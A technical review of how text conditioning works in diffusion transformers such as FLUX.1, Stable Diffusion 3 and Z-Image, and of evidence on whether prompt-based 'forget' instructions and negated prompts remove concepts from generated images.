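$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{bmatrix} Q_I K_I^\top & Q_I K_T^\top \\ Q_T K_I^\top & Q_T K_T^\top \end{bmatrix}\right) = \begin{bmatrix} A_{II} & A_{IT} \\ A_{TI} & A_{TT} \end{bmatrix}$$

$$O_I = A_{II}V_I + A_{IT}V_T, \qquad O_T = A_{TI}V_I + A_{TT}V_T$$

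The first subscript indicates which tokens supply the queries, and the second indicates which supply the keys. The upper right block, $A_{IT}$, therefore corresponds to the cross-attention in earlier models, with queries from the image and keys from the text. *Seg4Diff* (2025) labels this block "image-to-text", from query to key, although information flows from the text to the image. The upper left block is the image's attention to itself, which a U-Net computes in a separate layer.

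The upper right block differs from real cross-attention in one respect. The softmax makes each full row sum to one, so text and image tokens compete for the same weight. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score between image token $i$ and token $j$, the output for image token $i$ is

$$o_i = (1-\rho_i)\,o_i^{\text{image}} + \rho_i\,o_i^{\text{text}}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_{ij}} + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

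where $o_i^{\text{text}}$ is exactly what cross-attention would return for the same queries, keys and values, and $o_i^{\text{image}}$ is what attention among the image tokens would return. In a U-Net's cross-attention layer, the text always gets the full weight of one. In joint attention, an image token can give the text almost no weight in some blocks and a lot in others.

The lower row has no counterpart in a U-Net. Through $A_{TI}$, the text tokens attend to the image tokens, and the model adds the result to the text stream. By the second block, the vector at "Gogh" depends on the noisy image, and each later block changes it again. Or Greenberg reconstructed FLUX.1 from its source code and found that it starts each sampling step from the same encoder output, so the changed vectors don't carry over to the next step. But the latent changes between steps, so the vector at "Gogh" in the tenth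 block is different at every step.

An engineer who edits $W_K^T$ in a deep block therefore can't list in advance the vectors it will multiply, which is possible in a U-Net. It is also harder to tell which tokens carry the concept. If the half-finished picture looks like a van Gogh, information about that style can pass through $A_{TI}$ into the vector at a neutral word such as "portrait", and later blocks can read it from there. The equations permit this, but we can't tell from them how much it happens in a trained model.

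The lower right block, $A_{TT}$, contains the attention among text tokens, which affects where in a prompt an instruction can work. If the encoder is CLIP or a language model, ending a prompt with "but forget van Gogh" cannot change the encoder's vector for an earlier mention of the name. In FLUX.1's joint attention, however, every text token can attend to every other, whether earlier or later. The instruction can therefore change the representation of the earlier name inside the denoiser, though the model would still have to be trained for this to have the intended effect.

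### FLUX.1 and a 1024-pixel image

Black Forest Labs has not released official documentation of FLUX.1's architecture, so the details here come from Greenberg (2025), *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, an unofficial account based on the published code. Both of FLUX.1's encoders read the full prompt, but the denoiser uses their outputs differently. T5 supplies a sequence of up to 512 token vectors, and a linear layer brings each one to the denoiser's width of 3,072. CLIP supplies only a pooled embedding. The model brings this embedding to the same width and adds it to vectors for the time and the guidance scale, which FLUX.1 takes as an input. The sum sets the scales, shifts and gates. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering FLUX.1, describes the same division, with T5 for the detailed meaning of the prompt and CLIP for "global conditioning".

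The modulation applies to both the text and image streams, so CLIP's summary of the prompt also rescales the vectors that came from T5. A name in the prompt therefore reaches FLUX.1 through both T5 and CLIP, and removing it from T5's vectors leaves CLIP's version in place.

Stable Diffusion 3 is even more redundant, because CLIP supplies both kinds of input. Esser and colleagues join the pooled embeddings of its two CLIP encoders into one vector of 2,048 numbers. They also join the two CLIPs' vectors for each token, pad them with zeros to T5's width of 4,096, and combine the 77 CLIP tokens with 77 T5 tokens in one sequence. In the trial runs that preceded the final model, they blanked each of the three encoders independently with a probability of 46.4%. All three were blank in about 10% of training steps ($0.464^3$), and those steps taught the model the unconditional prediction that guidance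 requires. Exactly one encoder was active in about 35% of steps ($3 \times 0.536 \times 0.464^2$). A model trained this way often has to rely on a single encoder during training, so removing a name from one or two of the three may achieve little.

A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a latent of 128 by 128. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 both cut the latent into 2 by 2 patches and turn each patch into one token, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens. Each latent position has 16 numbers, so a patch holds 64, which a linear layer expands to the model's full width. With the text tokens added, FLUX.1 has 4,096 + 512 = 4,608 tokens and Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 + 154 = 4,250. In each head of each block, the attention scores divide as follows.

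| Block | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 with 512 text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image reads image | 16,777,216 (92.9%) | 16,777,216 (79.0%) |
| Image reads text (the old cross-attention) | 630,784 (3.5%) | 2,097,152 (9.9%) |
| Text reads image | 630,784 (3.5%) | 2,097,152 (9.9%) |
| Text reads text | 23,716 (0.1%) | 262,144 (1.2%) |

If all the attention scores were equal, the text's share of the weight, $\rho_i$, would be 512/4,608, or 11%, in FLUX.1 and under 4% in Stable Diffusion 3. Training moves some of these shares far from those values, since otherwise the prompt would have little influence. In the lower row, every text token can read from 4,096 image tokens and at most 512 text tokens, so the image can change the text representations considerably.

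FLUX.1 also gives every text token the same position, (0, 0, 0), while each image token gets its row and column. Attention alone ignores the order of the text vectors. The denoiser therefore depends on T5 to encode in those vectors that "van" comes before "Gogh", or which of two objects is "above" the other.

### Separate and shared weights

According to *ReFlex* (2025), FLUX.1 has 19 dual-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and image tokens, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. Papers on concept removal often call FLUX.1 a dual-stream model, even though two thirds of its blocks are single-stream.

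Z-Image shares weights almost throughout. Its text encoder is Qwen3-4B, a language model. As *Z-Image* (2025), the model's technical report, explains, text and image tokens first pass through two transformer blocks of their own, which bring the two kinds of vectors closer together. The model then joins them into one sequence and runs it through a backbone that makes no distinction between them:

$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} X_I \\ X_T \end{bmatrix} W_Q, \qquad K = \begin{bmatrix} X_I \\ X_T \end{bmatrix} W_K, \qquad V = \begin{bmatrix} X_I \\ X_T \end{bmatrix} W_V$$

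The attention matrix has the same four blocks as before, and the image still changes the text representations in every layer. Jiang and colleagues plotted the attention for a prompt about a girl with a wristwatch amid cherry blossoms and found that individual words received attention from distinct regions of the image. This suggests that the upper right block still behaves much like cross-attention. Unlike FLUX.1, Z-Image numbers its text tokens in order, so the denoiser has its own information about word order. Its modulation uses scales and gates but no shifts. The model has 30 layers and 6.15 billion parameters.

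The following table sorts the weights by the tokens whose vectors they multiply.

| Design | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL) | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention | $W_Q$ in cross-attention, attention within the image, convolutions | None |
| Transformer with cross-attention (PixArt-α) | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in cross-attention, adapter | $W_Q$ in cross-attention, attention within the image, feed-forward networks | None |
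| Dual-stream blocks (Stable Diffusion 3, first 19 blocks of FLUX.1) | One full set of attention, feed-forward and modulation weights | A second full set | None |
| Single-stream blocks (last 38 blocks of FLUX.1, backbone of Z-Image) | None | None | All attention and feed-forward weights |

Chen and colleagues counted the parameters of these designs, and their counts can be used to estimate how much of each layer processes text. For a model of width $D$, a PixArt-α layer has about $16D^2$ weights, and an eighth of them, $2D^2$, are in the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. A dual-stream layer has $36D^2$, divided equally between text and image. In a single-stream layer, all $12D^2$ attention and feed-forward weights process both text and image. Editing the text weights of a PixArt-α or dual-stream layer can change the picture only through the information that attention passes from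 text to image. Editing a single-stream matrix also directly changes how the model processes the image, and Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary removal methods reduced Z-Image's pictures to noise for this reason.

Developers could avoid that problem by going back to separate weights, but the evidence on whether these also make better pictures is mixed. Esser and colleagues trained several designs on 12 million captioned images. Separate weights did clearly better than cross-attention, and shared weights did worst. Giving CLIP tokens and T5 tokens their own weights as well, for three sets in all, added only a small gain. Chen and colleagues objected that the dataset was small and that the comparison ignored the extra parameters that separate weights add. On 1.5 billion images, their shared-weight model with 321 million parameters scored 70.4 on GenEval, against 69.8 for a separate-weight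 model with 631 million. At their smallest scale, the separate-weight model had a considerably lower prediction error, but the gap closed as the models grew to several billion parameters.

Zeng and colleagues again favoured separate weights, even with the number of parameters fixed. With the small adapter, their dual-stream model scored 86.82 on DPG-Bench and the single-stream one 85.89. The larger adapter nearly closed that gap (87.67 against 87.64), though the dual-stream model stayed ahead on text rendering (0.576 against 0.472). Separate weights may partly make up for an adapter that is too small to translate the encoder's vectors. If so, models with a good adapter lose little by sharing weights, and developers have a reason to keep sharing them for efficiency.

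### What keys and values each contribute

Attention returns a weighted average of the values, so a concept's content should be in its value vectors, while its keys help determine where in the picture that content goes. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 by swapping parts of the joint attention between a prompt for a cat and a prompt for a dog. Swapping the keys changed the picture little, but swapping the values turned the cat into a dog and the dog into a cat.

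The result fits the mathematics, and it encouraged Zhou and colleagues to build a removal method that acts on the text values. But it illustrates the point with only one pair of animals, which may exaggerate the contrast between keys and values. The animal word plays a similar role in the cat and dog prompts, so their keys probably direct attention to much the same part of the picture. Exchanging keys between "a cat on a chair" and "a chair on a cat" could well change the image more. The test supports the view that values determine what appears, but it is weaker evidence that keys don't matter.

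A second experiment in the same paper tested which tokens' values matter by setting some of them to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the values at the words that describe the subject removed Snoopy. For nudity, zeroing the values at the end-of-text tokens worked better, which makes sense if no single word in the prompt specifies nudity and CLIP's causal attention gathers the overall meaning near the end. In FLUX.1, neither intervention reliably removed the target.

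Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to T5, whose bidirectional attention spreads a concept over the whole sequence. This is plausible, but FLUX.1 differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in other ways that could explain the result. Its pooled CLIP embedding can convey Snoopy without any text value, and its joint attention can copy information between text tokens or from the picture into the text. Testing T5 in a plain cross-attention model would avoid both complications.

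### Where transformers read spatial relations

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, ran such an experiment, but on spatial words such as "above" rather than on a character. They trained small PixArt-style transformers from scratch on prompts such as "red square above blue circle", with three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. Some models used T5-XXL as their encoder. Others used random embeddings, in which each word has a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the sentence. These vectors contain nothing about the other words in the prompt, so the vector at "circle" contains nothing about "above", and the denoiser has to combine the words itself.

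Both kinds of model learned the task about equally well. The largest models got the relation right in 84% of images with random embeddings and 81% with T5. When Wang, Fan and Pan left out the encoding of word order, accuracy fell to 21%, because cross-attention could no longer distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square".

With random embeddings, the denoiser used two attention heads in sequence. The first, in layer 2, attends to the relation word from the first sampling step, before any picture has formed. Its query and key matrices match the word with positions on the canvas, so that "above" scores highest at the top and lower further down. The head's output marks the positions where the first object should go. A second head, in layer 4, becomes active a few steps later and brings the shape word's content to the marked positions. Disabling the first head's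 attention to relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while disabling other heads had negligible effects. Disabling the second head's attention to object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. To test whether the second head depends on the first, Wang, Fan and Pan fed it the first head's output together with the position codes. This was enough to make the marked positions attend to "square", and there was no clear pattern without the marks.

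In the T5 models, by contrast, masking the relation word barely affected the image. Masking the first shape word reduced relation accuracy by 15%, and masking the second reduced the accuracy of shapes, colour pairings and relations by 50%. T5 had already encoded the relation in the vector of the second shape word, and the denoiser got both the shape and the relation from that vector. Wang, Fan and Pan confirmed this by changing only that vector. They estimated a component for each relation, then subtracted the "lower left" component from the vector at "square" and added a multiple of the "lower right" one. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. A version trained with CLIP gave results comparable to T5's.

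The T5 models were fragile because they encoded so much in one vector. Adding "the" before the second object lowered relation accuracy from 81% to 50%, although the model still paired the right colours with the right shapes in 89% of images. The same change did not harm the model with random embeddings. Part of this fragility must come from the training set's tiny vocabulary and rigid sentences, since commercial models are trained on text with "the" in many different positions.

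Wang, Fan and Pan examined PixArt-Sigma, a public model that uses T5 and cross-attention, to find out whether the pattern extends beyond toy models. PixArt-Sigma is poor at spatial relations and achieved meaningful accuracy on only eight of 30 object pairs. For those pairs, the spatial information was present in both the relation word and the object words, so a large model may mix the two strategies. If names behave like relations, erasing the vectors at "van" and "Gogh" would leave some information about the painter in the vectors of the surrounding words. In PixArt-Sigma, only the text encoder can copy that information to other words, whereas in FLUX.1 and Z-Image the denoiser can make more copies in every block.

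## Telling a CLIP-conditioned model to forget

Asking an image model to forget van Gogh is an example of instruction-based unlearning, in which a user asks a model in plain language, at the time of use, to behave as if it did not know something. Researchers first tried this on language models, where it often works. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on Stable Diffusion in April 2026, it had almost no effect, partly because a language model can respond to such a request in ways that an image model can't.

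### Unlearning by prompt in language models

Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to *In-Context Unlearning* by Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023). Pawelczyk and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt and never told a model to forget anything, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as using simple natural-language instructions. They fine-tuned language models of up to about 7 billion parameters on tasks such as labelling film reviews positive or negative. To remove the influence of one review, they put it at the start of the prompt with the wrong label, added two to six other reviews with correct labels, and then asked for a prediction. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about that review, ideally to what it would have been without training on it. The correct examples keep the model from overcorrecting.

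They checked the result with a statistical test that uses a model's loss on an example to infer whether the model was trained on it. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of models that were not trained on the example. After a perfect removal, it would also flag only 1% of the models that were. On a question-answering task with ten examples to remove, the prompt reduced this rate from 2.47% to 1.40%, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. In a separate experiment on film reviews, the method worked less well when the prompt gave the review's correct label, or when it gave a wrong label for a different review. The model was therefore responding to the wrong label for that particular review.

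Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, object that this tests classification rather than knowledge, and that producing a wrong answer is not the same as forgetting. It is also very different from a request to forget van Gogh, because a concept is not a single training example whose label someone can flip.

A few months later, *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested a written request to forget. The same short instruction was put before each of 300 questions about Harry Potter, telling the model to unlearn the books and answer "as if you never knew about it". GPT-4 then rated each answer's familiarity with the books from 0 to 5. The instruction halved the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 13-billion version with the instruction did better than the 7-billion version fine-tuned for 20 steps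 to forget the books. GPT-4, given the same instruction, did better than all the Llama models.

The request can also fail completely. Thaker and colleagues tried a similar one on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, and the model's responses did not change. The model's only information about these authors came from fine-tuning on questions and answers. The request may have failed because fine-tuning on these fixed pairs, whose answers the model had mostly memorised word for word, weakened its tendency to follow instructions. Even where the request worked, it had side effects. The Harry Potter text reduced Llama 2's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%.

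Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, used almost the same wording for real celebrities and averaged the results over 100 of them. They scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how much of the correct answer it contained. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the score fell from 76.4 to 1.9 on ordinary questions and from 77.7 to 10.3 on questions they rewrote to draw out the answer. But the score for closely related knowledge also fell, from 90.7 to 55.7. A model that forgets Stephen King should still know who starred in the film of *The Shining*. Phi-3 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, fell only from 47.4 to 34.6 on ordinary questions. Jin and colleagues attributed the difference to how well each model follows instructions.

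Llama 3 usually complied by refusing to answer, but a prompt can also ask for wrong answers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), the comparison prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly about certain authors and correctly about everything else. Research on refusal continues, and *ICCU* (2026) puts refusal rules in the prompt to handle a growing list of things to forget. A diffusion model has no equivalent of "I don't know" because it produces a picture for every request, so it would have to determine what to draw in place of the forgotten concept.

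None of this removes knowledge from the language model. Takashiro and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral to answer "forgot" whenever a pair of special markers in the prompt enclosed the relevant fact. They then converted the internal vectors at each layer into word predictions. When the markers enclosed "Paris" and the question was about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" still appeared among the predictions until "forgot" replaced it in the last layer. They describe this as pretending to forget. Their averages are less clear-cut. They counted the layers at which the correct answer ranked first, and no model averaged more than 0.42. If we take their formula literally, the answer didn't rank first at any layer for most questions. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge must still be in the model in some form.

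### The test on Stable Diffusion

Zhang and colleagues began each prompt with "Please forget anything about" a target, then added "Please help me generate a picture of" the same target. The targets included objects, people and styles. The van Gogh prompt still produced realistic portraits of the painter and pictures with his characteristic brush strokes and colours. Rephrasing the instruction or making it more emphatic did not help much.

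To find out where the instruction was failing, they took measurements in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the finished pictures. The text measurements used ten concepts and the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the pictures, they generated eight images per concept for each type of prompt, including a plain request, the request to forget, and a control that repeated the concept without asking the model to forget it. The control matters because adding words to a prompt changes its vector somewhat, whatever the words mean.

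For the text encoder, they compared each prompt with a simple reference text such as "a photo of Vincent van Gogh". If $E$ is the encoder, a working instruction should at least give

$$\cos\big(E(p_{\text{forget}}),\,E(p_{\text{reference}})\big) < \cos\big(E(p_{\text{plain}}),\,E(p_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

For the pictures, they measured CLIP similarity between each image and the same reference text. For attention, they calculated how much of it the image positions gave to the concept's tokens, on average over all sampling steps:

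$$M = \frac{1}{SN}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k\in C} a_{jk}^{(s)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of sampling steps, $N$ is the number of image positions, and $C$ is the set of the concept's tokens. The weight $a_{jk}^{(s)}$ is the attention from position $j$ to token $k$ at step $s$, combined over layers and heads. The changes relative to the plain request were as follows.

| Measurement | Mean change | Median change |
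|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompt to reference text | −0.045 | −0.034 |
| Similarity of image to reference text | −0.0006 | −0.0017 |
| Attention to the concept's tokens | −0.0041 | −0.0025 |

The text similarity fell on average, so the inequality held. But the prompts with the instruction were about as similar to the reference as the control prompts were, so most of the drop seems to come from the prompt being longer and worded differently.

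Zhang and colleagues also deleted words from the prompts that contained the instruction, to see which ones mattered. Deleting the concept's name lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting instruction words such as "forget" and "anything" raised it by 0.027. So the instruction words move the vector slightly away from the concept, but the name has about nine times as much influence. The comparison favours the name, since the reference text contains the name and not the instruction.

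The small effect on the text almost disappeared in the images. Similarity fell for 60% of the concepts, which is close to what chance would produce. The mean change was 0.06 points on the 100-point scale that many papers use for CLIP scores. Prompts with a negation did not consistently reduce similarity either.

The attention results suggest why. The instruction words received noticeable attention, but the concept's tokens kept nearly all of theirs throughout sampling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruction reaches the denoiser without overriding the concept.

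### An example of diluted attention

A small calculation shows how an instruction can take attention away from a name and still leave its content in the picture. Suppose that an image position scores "picture" at 1 and "van Gogh", treated here as a single token, at 2. The softmax gives the name a weight of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^1+e^2} = \frac{7.39}{2.72+7.39} = 0.73$$

Now add "forget" with a score of 1 and "anything" with a score of 0. The name's own score hasn't changed, but the denominator is larger:

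$$\frac{e^2}{e^1+e^2+e^1+e^0} = \frac{7.39}{13.83} = 0.53$$

The template also mentions the name twice, which restores most of the lost weight.

| Words in the prompt | "picture" | "van Gogh" (total) | "forget" | "anything" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.27 | 0.73 | none | none |
| Instruction added, name once | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Instruction added, name twice | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

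The image position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. Suppose that one entry of each value vector measures features typical of van Gogh, and that this entry is 1 for his name and 0 for every other word. This entry in the output is then 0.73 with the plain prompt, 0.53 with the instruction and one mention of the name, and 0.70 with two mentions. The instruction lowers the value by shifting weight to other words, but it doesn't remove the van Gogh features.

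To cancel him, the value at "forget" would need a negative entry in the same place. With one mention of the name, the required entry $v$ satisfies

$$0.534 + 0.197\,v = 0, \qquad v \approx -2.7$$

and with two mentions it would have to be about −5.4. Negative entries are perfectly possible, because only the weights have to be positive. The difficulty is that "forget" comes before the name. CLIP's causal attention gives it the same vector whether the next words are "anything about van Gogh" or "anything about pandas", and cross-attention turns that vector into the same value every time. That single value can't be the opposite of van Gogh in one prompt and the opposite of a panda in the next.

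Only tokens at or after the name can produce a cancellation that depends on the target. CLIP could in principle use "forget" to change the vector at "van Gogh", but learning to do this would have done little to reduce its training loss.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the instruction words replace padding rather than make the sequence longer, so they reduce attention to the name only if they attract more attention than the padding did. The remaining padding can also carry information about van Gogh, so attention to the name alone doesn't measure his full influence on the image. Changing the values is a more direct test. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, setting the values at the subject's words to zero removed Snoopy.

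The repeated name also makes the attention result harder to interpret. If $C$ includes both mentions in the template, as the definition suggests, the repetition may hide most of the dilution that the instruction causes. Zhang and colleagues give the attention change only relative to the plain request. Comparing the request to forget with the repeat control instead would better separate the effect of repetition from that of dilution.

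### Problems with the request and the measurements

The template's first sentence is an instruction to forget a concept, and its second is a request for a picture of that same concept. A model that draws van Gogh has followed the second sentence but ignored the first. A human illustrator given this request might also draw van Gogh, or ask what to draw instead. The Harry Potter prompts contain a similar conflict between the instruction and the question, but they also include a way to resolve it, which is to answer as someone who had never heard of the books would. The image template includes no such alternative. Failure on this template therefore doesn't show whether the model can't process "forget" or whether the direct request for a picture outweighs it.

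Zhang and colleagues partly address this with another prompt. They had a language model rewrite the request to ask only for an image that doesn't rely on any information, style or visual attributes associated with van Gogh. This prompt doesn't ask for a picture of van Gogh, but SDXL still tended to produce one, and the same happened with Mickey Mouse. This is better evidence that the model treats a name as something to draw even when the sentence excludes it.

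These images, made on a public website and presented as examples without success rates, are still limited evidence. The name is also the only specific thing in the prompt that the model could draw. A fairer test would add a subject, such as "a wheat field at dusk that is not in the style of van Gogh", and compare the pictures with those for "a wheat field at dusk". If the pictures made with the exclusion looked more like van Gogh's, mentioning him would clearly have backfired.

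The sample is also small, with only 80 images per type of prompt (eight for each of ten concepts), and the paper reports no confidence intervals for the average changes. The instruction might slightly weaken some concepts without this experiment detecting it. But removal requires a large, reliable effect, which would probably have shown up even in 80 images. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the instruction doesn't remove concepts than that it does nothing.

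The evaluation also uses CLIP, for both the prompts and the pictures. The text comparison uses one vector per prompt, but the denoiser receives 77, and a change in some of these might hardly affect the comparison. For the pictures, a single similarity score combines different kinds of resemblance. A portrait of an unknown red-bearded man and a starry landscape with thick brush strokes could both score fairly high against "a photo of Vincent van Gogh", although only the landscape imitates his style and neither shows his face. Human raters, or separate classifiers for faces and styles, could tell these cases apart. However, the example pictures agree with the scores, so this problem is unlikely to have reversed the main result.

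Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that prompt-level instructions are fundamentally limited in diffusion models, and that reliable unlearning needs more than instructions at the time of use. That need not mean changing the model's weights. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026), a survey, lists negative prompts among the ways to steer a diffusion model away from a concept while leaving them unchanged. Users also enter negative prompts as text at the time of use, but the sampler explicitly subtracts their effect, so the text encoder doesn't have to represent "forget" as an instruction.

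The conclusion is also broader than the models studied can support. CLIP produces all the text vectors in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they studied systems with CLIP-style encoders and that the findings may not extend to models with fundamentally different conditioning.

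## Whether written exclusions work with other text encoders

A short literature search in October 2026 found no test that gives the "forget van Gogh" prompt to Qwen-Image, Z-Image or another model that uses a language model as its encoder, so the evidence here is indirect. Most of it concerns exclusions such as "a desk without a lamp", which describe a picture, whereas "forget van Gogh" is a command. Models that can't leave out the lamp are unlikely to follow the command, and even those that can leave it out might not.

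### Colours, materials and positions

In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) gave eleven model configurations the same 4,800 prompts and generated four images for each, 211,200 in all, with the negative-prompt field left empty. Some prompts require a property ("a red cup") and some forbid one ("a non-red cup"). Longer prompts combine up to four such statements. The properties are colour, material, direction, nearness, relative size and depth. Every object in the prompt has to appear, so a model can't pass "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench.

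Separate vision programs detect the objects, compare their colours and materials, and measure their positions. To check this scoring, three people labelled each of 600 images. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 between the automatic verdicts and the human majority, and 0.66 between individual annotators and their colleagues. On negated statements, it fell to 0.56 for the programs and 0.60 for the annotators.

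The table gives the percentage of images that satisfied prompts with a single statement.

| Model | Text encoder | One positive statement | One negated statement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 36.1 | 44.1 | 80.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP | CLIP adapted to negation | 35.7 | 44.3 | 80.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 57.9 | 47.5 | 105.4 |
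| HiDream-I1 | CLIP, T5 and a language model | 54.8 | 43.9 | 98.7 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Language model (Qwen3-4B) | 63.7 | 31.4 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | Vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) | 67.5 | 35.2 | 102.7 |
| FLUX.2-dev | Language model (Mistral Small) | 76.3 | 42.6 | 118.9 |

Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on the negated statement, and the two exceptions are the versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Because a model can satisfy a negated statement by accident, the table doesn't show that the oldest model handles "not" best or that language-model encoders make negation worse.

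### How much of a score could be luck

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is bad at placing objects. When the prompt is for a backpack above a parking meter, the model often fails by putting the backpack somewhere else. The same mistake can count as a pass when the prompt is for a backpack that is not above the parking meter.

The sum in the last column helps to separate luck from a real response to the negation. Let $q$ be the share of images with the right objects in the right numbers, and let $a$ be the share of those images in which the positive statement holds. The positive prompt then scores $qa$. If the word "not" has no effect, the negated prompt produces the same mixture of images and passes whenever the statement fails to hold, which gives

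$$qa + q(1-a) = q \le 1$$

The benchmark passes a negated statement exactly when the matching positive one would fail, provided the objects are there. If a model ignores "not", its two scores therefore can't add up to more than 100%, apart from sampling error.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's total of 80.2 is what we would expect if negation had no effect and the model got the objects right in 80% of its images. FLUX.2-dev's 118.9 would be impossible if negation had no effect, so negation must have changed some of its images. Sampling error alone could explain why Qwen-Image's 102.7 exceeds 100, since each score can vary by about 2 points. But missing and surplus objects caused 28% of all failed statements, so $q$ is probably well below 100% for most models, and "not" probably has a larger effect than these totals suggest.

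Written exclusions still fall far short of what a user wants. Across the models, accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% when the prompt required a colour to 31.3% when it forbade one. Suppose that 95% of the images had the right objects. A model that ignored "non-" would then score about 10% on the negated prompts. A model that dropped the word "red" would score about 86% if an unspecified cup comes out red one time in ten. The actual 31.3% is much closer to the score for ignoring "non-". Elfatairy and colleagues suggest adding prompts that omit the property, which would replace these assumed figures with measurements.

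Of the 280,067 statements that failed, 41.5% failed because the picture contained what the prompt forbade. For colour, the share was 61%. Models did worse when prompts combined statements, and the best model satisfied only 8.4% of prompts with two required and two forbidden properties.

These results can't be used to rank the encoders. A better model draws a red cup more reliably, so its score can fall further when the prompt says "non-red" and the negation has no effect. FLUX.2-klein-9B, a smaller relative of FLUX.2-dev, had the largest drop, from 72.8% to 29.0%. Janus-Pro-7B, which generates images token by token instead of by diffusion, went from 55.2% to 54.8%. The models also differ in their training data, denoisers and number of sampling steps, which ranged from 4 to 50. Two of them ran with weights compressed to 4 bits.

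### Replacing CLIP with NegationCLIP

A cleaner experiment would change only the encoder. Elfatairy and colleagues came close when they replaced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on additional data to be more sensitive to negation. Accuracy across all prompts rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, a smaller change than the 0.7 points that chance alone can produce.

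They infer that encoding "not red" differently from "red" helps only if the denoiser can use the difference, and that better results probably require training on negated text. This is reasonable, because this denoiser had learned to work with the original CLIP. But the experiment doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the original ran at a guidance scale of 9.0 and the modified version at 7.5. Wang and colleagues found in their encoder comparison that guidance can affect scores more than the encoder does.

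NegationCLIP may also not represent these particular negations much better than CLIP does. Elfatairy and colleagues tried both as automatic judges of the 600 labelled images, and both correlated only weakly with people's judgments. The rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 16.6 for NegationCLIP and 13.1 for the CLIP score, compared with 65.1 for the benchmark's own method. If NegationCLIP hardly distinguishes a non-wooden bench from a wooden one, we learn little from the swap about what the denoiser could do with a better encoder.

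### Whole objects

Leaving out an entire object is closer to concept removal, but the benchmark above never tests it. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its benchmark, T2I-NSI, which has 759,869 pairs of prompts, such as "An ambulance is on the road" and "There is not an ambulance on the road". The researchers generated images for about 152,000 of these pairs with each of three open models. They started both images in a pair from the same random noise, so that differences between them came mainly from the wording.

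Three programs then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how confident they are that the target appears in each picture. One is CLIP, one answers questions about images, and one detects objects. All three receive only a positive description such as "lit lamp", because vision models often mishandle negated questions. If $R^+$ is the median of the three scores for the picture from the positive prompt and $R^-$ is the median for the other picture, the Negation Sensitivity Index is

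$$\text{NSI} = R^+ - R^-$$

A value of 1 means that the target appears when the prompt includes it and disappears when the prompt excludes it, while 0 means that the exclusion made no measurable difference. The average leaves out pairs with $R^+$ below 0.3, where the model hardly drew the target, and gives less weight to pairs for which the three programs give conflicting results.

| Model | Pairs | NSI |
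|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | about 152,000 | 0.020 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | about 152,000 | 0.031 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | about 152,000 | 0.038 |
| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 |

The closed models in the last three rows received different prompts from the open ones. Gautam and colleagues therefore ran the open models on the closed models' prompts, and the gap remained. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, while the three open models averaged 0.027. They tested the commercial services from the outside, so the result doesn't show whether the encoder, the denoiser or an earlier step such as prompt rewriting causes the gap.

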